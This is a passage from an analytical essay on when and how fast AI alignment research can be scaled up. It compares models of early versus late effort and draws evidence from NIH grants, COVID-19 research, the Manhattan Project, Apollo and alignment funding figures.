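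*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) drops a different assumption, that safety effort doesn't affect when capabilities arrive. It divides a leading company's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving some of it from capability research to safety research delays each level of capability. A surge of that kind would raise the completion probability both by adding effort and by delaying arrival. The worked example leaves out the delay, so it understates the effect of surges that take resources from capability research. A surge paid for by outside donors or staffed by people from other fields wouldn't cause this delay.

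### What holds across the models

All the models that include a choice of timing favour doing more work early when transformative AI is likely to arrive soon. This result is fairly robust, because Cook and Corlouer's model and Dickens's model both reach it despite using different success curves and valuing leftover money differently. They disagree so much on the spending rate, 5% or 30% a year, that neither number should guide a budget.

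If transformative AI is far off, growth in the field's capacity matters more than research done today. The worked example shows this, as do Cook and Corlouer's simpler model, the labour version of Dickens's model, and Cotton-Barratt's second model. All four give this result partly because they assume that growth of around 20% a year can continue for decades. If growth flattens in the 2030s, recruiting early is still worthwhile, but its advantage over research is smaller.

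In the threshold models, wide uncertainty about the difficulty also limits how much any one decision can matter. If the required effort is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, doubling all the work the field will ever do raises the completion probability by ten percentage points. Whether effort grows, plateaus or surges is decisive only for people who believe they know the required effort to within about a factor of ten.

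The models differ most in the effect of late effort. In the worked example with arrival after three years, a tenfold surge gives a 24% completion probability if the crowding exponent is 1 and 13% if it is 0.5. With the exponent of 0.05 that Cook and Corlouer assume for money spent on research after an alarm, the probability is 7%, the same as with no surge.

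## How much research late money and late recruits can produce

The surge in the worked example adds 5,400 people to the field on a single day, and each of them immediately does as much as someone who has worked on alignment for years. In reality, funders would have to find these people and persuade them to switch to alignment, and the newcomers would have to learn the field. Alignment research has never grown tenfold in two years, so evidence on what such a surge would produce has to come from elsewhere.

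### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best estimate of what it costs to get scientists to change topics comes from medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also runs competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied which scientists entered. He used an algorithm to measure how closely each topic resembled a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how much extra money made up for a less familiar topic.

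*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) concludes that even a small change in a scientist's research direction takes substantial funding. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work takes roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

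One standard deviation is a small step. The appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* uses the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that virologist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Moving from computer vision to alignment, for example, is probably a much bigger change.

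Money also influenced who applied much less than familiarity did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

At $4 million each, 5,400 scientists would cost about $22 billion. This figure is crude, because Myers studied small changes by individual scientists, and the price might rise as fewer willing scientists remained. But there are reasons to think alignment would be cheaper. The NIH often uses these competitions for topics that scientists neglect, whereas alignment fellowships turn away most applicants. A single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher who moves to alignment can reuse most of the same tools. The $4 million also pays for the research itself.

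Myers then compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. That is discouraging for a funder who wants to redirect a field permanently, but it may be long enough for a late surge, which only has to last until transformative AI arrives. Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

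People who move into a new field may produce less influential work. Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further a paper is from its author's earlier research, the less influential it tends to be, including among scientists who turned to COVID-19. They call this the "pivot penalty." Some of it may reflect a newcomer's lack of reputation in the new field rather than weaker research.

### How fast science turned to COVID-19

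In the last four months of 2019, the medical database PubMed added fewer than 80 papers a month on subjects related to COVID-19. By May 2020 it was adding nearly 9,000 a month, according to *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature*.

Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) found in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* that about 720,000 authors had published on COVID-19 by August 2021, over 7% of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. Among authors with at least five full papers in their careers, 245,000 published on it for the first time in 2020. The highest one-year figure for any of the five other diseases in the study was 18,000, for HIV/AIDS in 2016.

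Most researchers who published on COVID-19 didn't move far from their usual fields. Among authors in emergency and critical care medicine, 37% published on COVID-19, compared with 32% of virologists and only 1.7% of authors in physics and astronomy. About 28% of COVID-19 authors published this work mainly outside their three usual subfields. One was an expert on solar cells who wrote about the epidemiology of COVID-19 among healthcare workers.

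The number of authors is a poor measure of researcher-years, because someone who co-wrote a single letter to a journal counts the same as someone who worked on vaccines full time. Only 54% of the publications were research articles, and about 9,800 of the 720,000 authors had ten or more publications. The data also don't distinguish scientists who gave up their earlier research from those who added COVID-19 to it.

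Most COVID-19 clinical trials added to existing research instead of displacing it. Agarwal and Gaule's *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation* reports that researchers worldwide started nearly 40% more trials in 2020 than in 2019, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2%. This is good evidence that research can expand quickly when there is enough money and an urgent need. By June 2021 funders had committed about $14 billion directly to COVID-19 research and $173 billion to vaccines and treatments.

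A lot of the research was probably poor. Ioannidis and colleagues did not assess quality themselves, but they cite many surveys that did, and conclude that much of the research, perhaps most, may be of low quality. Peer review may miss the errors because reviewers, like the authors, can lack the relevant expertise.

The response still produced vaccines within a year. Developers could build on years of research into related coronaviruses, and clinical trials gave them a fairly clear answer about whether a vaccine worked, regardless of bad papers elsewhere. Alignment has no equivalent of the clinical trial for systems more capable than the people checking them, so weak research could do more harm there.

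### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

President Roosevelt approved the development of an atomic bomb in January 1942. Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked two and a half years later, in mid-1944, at about 125,000 people. Most of them were building or running the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and far fewer were scientists. The first test took place in July 1945.

President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961. NASA and its contractors employed about 47,000 people in 1960 and about 410,000 at the peak in 1965. Even with a president's backing and a large budget, Apollo took about four years to reach its full size, and the landing came about four years after that, in July 1969.

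Both projects began after scientists had settled most of the basic science. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and by the time Roosevelt gave his approval, physicists had good reason to think that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium would explode. The physics of rockets and orbits was much older than Apollo, and a person had already orbited the Earth. The engineers still had very hard problems to solve, but they knew what they were trying to build and could tell whether it worked.

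The bomb project offers one example that favours the late-surge view. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the design they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around a different design and tested it successfully about a year later. A large, experienced staff can overcome an unexpected obstacle quickly if the goal is clear, but Los Alamos already had that staff when the obstacle appeared.

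A two- or three-year surge in funding and hiring could achieve a lot if alignment is mainly an engineering problem. It would achieve much less if researchers first have to discover what a solution would look like, just as the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers could not have built a bomb before fission was discovered in 1938.

### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks alignment requires a lot of serial work. Ord's 2014 essay also gave serial work as a reason to start early. In Soares's simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join.

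In this model, if AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 years of the work that can be divided among researchers. Soares uses the example to criticise researchers who justify speeding up AI capabilities by saying their work helps alignment even more.

He made the numbers up, but he has a historical argument for expecting serial work. He thinks a technical field often develops around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts, finds a better way to see the problem. If alignment has to go through this three times, he doubts the field could do it in five years, whatever its size. He thinks the world will have at most a handful of years once early AGI exists.

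The history can also be read more optimistically. Soares thinks that Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each required a researcher to withdraw for a few years. Ord's distribution gives about a 50% chance that there is time for one step of that length before transformative AI arrives. Soares's pessimism depends on alignment needing several such steps in a row, and nobody knows how many it needs.

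The opposing view is that much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, which can be split among many researchers. Soares largely accepts this about the experiments, and says that the closer research is to observing how today's systems behave, the more people can do it at once. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures separately, and a hundred failures could presumably be divided up just as well. The disagreement is over whether enough of these experiments would solve the alignment problem.

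A serial minimum would change the comparison between trajectories. Suppose the worked example also required a chain of work that takes ten years from today, however many people work on it. The completion probability would then be zero if transformative AI arrived after three or five years. The average over the four arrival dates would fall from 27% to 21% under growth, from 27% to 15% under the surge, and from 45% to 23% with AI labour. Growth loses the least because most of its advantage comes when transformative AI arrives late.

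AI systems might shorten the chain where extra people can't, because a researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes a line of thought sooner. They would still have to wait for experiments. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training a model involves many computations that depend on earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

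### Evidence on the crowding exponent

Economists estimate how much crowding reduces research output by comparing inputs, such as spending or full-time researchers, with outputs, such as patents. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of these methods, describes a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to inputs. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes" because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way.

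That suggests an exponent well below 1, so the worked example's starting assumption is probably too generous. Cook's guess for research spending, 0.3 with a range of 0.1 to 0.6, is consistent with this. The tables that use an exponent of 0.5, near the top of his range, may therefore still overstate what a surge would achieve.

Research productivity can also fall over time as the easier ideas run out. This is separate from crowding, which depends on how many people work at the same moment. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of research effort with the growth of what it produced and found that productivity had fallen in many fields. For instance, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the formula for the completion probability, this decline is part of required effort. If it applies to alignment, anyone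 who estimates the remaining work from the pace of early progress will guess too low.

Nobody seems to have measured the crowding exponent for alignment, and there is no agreed unit of output to measure it with. Conference papers don't work as the unit, because their number has grown so much faster than McAleese's headcount that the exponent would be almost 4, but it can't exceed 1.

The estimates from economics may also be a poor guide to a sudden surge. Trammell argues that the usual growth models wrongly assume that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. In his example, engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many join the team, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably several times over. At any moment a field can use only so many researchers, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

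This limit matters most for AI labour. In the worked example with arrival after three years and an exponent of 0.5, the equivalent of 60,000 AI researchers gives a completion probability of 18%. If the field could use only 6,000 of them, the probability would be 10%, compared with 7% for flat effort. Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly. But they also have similar biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

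### A surge with realistic newcomers

The table applies the evidence from other fields to the tenfold surge in people, using the worked example in which transformative AI arrives after three years. In the first row, 5,400 newcomers start two years before arrival, and each later row adds one more difficulty.

| Assumption | Completion probability |
|---|---|
| All newcomers start at once and match existing researchers | 24% |
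| They join at a steady rate over the two years | 18% |
| Each is also half as productive as an existing researcher | 13% |
| The crowding exponent is also 0.5 | 9% |
| No surge | 7% |

The 50% productivity figure is an assumption, since the pivot penalty measures the influence of papers rather than the amount of useful work. Steady hiring over two years is optimistic, because Apollo took about four years to grow by a smaller factor. The table also leaves out the time existing researchers would spend training nine newcomers each.

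In the last case, 5,400 people add about two percentage points. A surge that started four or five years before arrival would add more, because more of the newcomers would have time to learn the subject. The late-surge view therefore depends on people recognising the signs of transformative AI several years ahead, or on newcomers who already have most of the skills.

### What a billion dollars would pay for

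Resolution's $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety, is a small test of how fast money can become research. Resolution says $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, but Resolution's plan for 40 to 80 staff covers two years.

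If Resolution grew steadily to 60 researchers over two years and stayed at that size for a third year, it would accumulate 120 researcher-years, compared with 180 if everyone had started on the first day. If the $108 million base lasted those three years, each researcher-year would cost about $900,000, including computing power and non-technical staff. This is only an illustration, because the grant's length is not public and some of the base is for regranting. Resolution says its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

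The average cost per person across the whole field is lower. It was about $500,000 in 2025, but that counts about 190 people at AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which pay their own staff. Without them, the average is about $620,000. At that price, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would pay for about 1,600 person-years, more than the entire technical and non-technical field worked in 2025. At $900,000 per person, it would pay for about 1,100.

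Much of this money will go to people who already work in the field. Coefficient's 2026 commitments are about $650 million higher than in 2025. If grants last two years on average, the increase would pay for roughly 360 to 520 extra people over that time. At 21% growth, a field of 1,100 would add about 230 people in a year, so organisations would have to hire about twice as fast as usual to spend the whole increase on new staff. Any money they couldn't spend that way would go to higher salaries, computing power or reserves.

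Money is probably not what prevents a tenfold surge. Paying 5,400 more people would cost $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year, or 3–4% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away. Finding that many suitable people, and enough researchers to supervise them, would be harder. Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It says money is worth more to its grantees today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

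### How to tell whether the field is absorbing the money

The simplest sign would be filled posts, which funders could track by publishing how many staff each large grant was meant to pay for and how many the organisation had a year later. If Coefficient releases Resolution's extra $52 million, that would be encouraging but ambiguous unless the two organisations also said how many people Resolution had hired, because the money also depends on computing needs.

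The field also has to gain people overall, since hiring someone from another safety organisation may leave a vacancy there. A useful count would separate newcomers to the field from recruits who moved between safety organisations, and record how many of the newcomers can supervise others.

The time to a first result would show how long newcomers take to become useful. Most Anthropic fellows have published research from a four-month project, so a supervised newcomer can produce something within months. Scientists who arrive with their own research agenda may need much longer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a rising number of papers proved to be weak evidence of progress, so the number of results that other teams reproduce or use would be a better measure.

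For AI labour, researchers could measure the crowding exponent directly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Anthropic's experiment used five agents for each alignment failure. Repeating it with 50 and then 500 would show how quickly the gains from adding agents shrink, at least for failures that researchers can already score.
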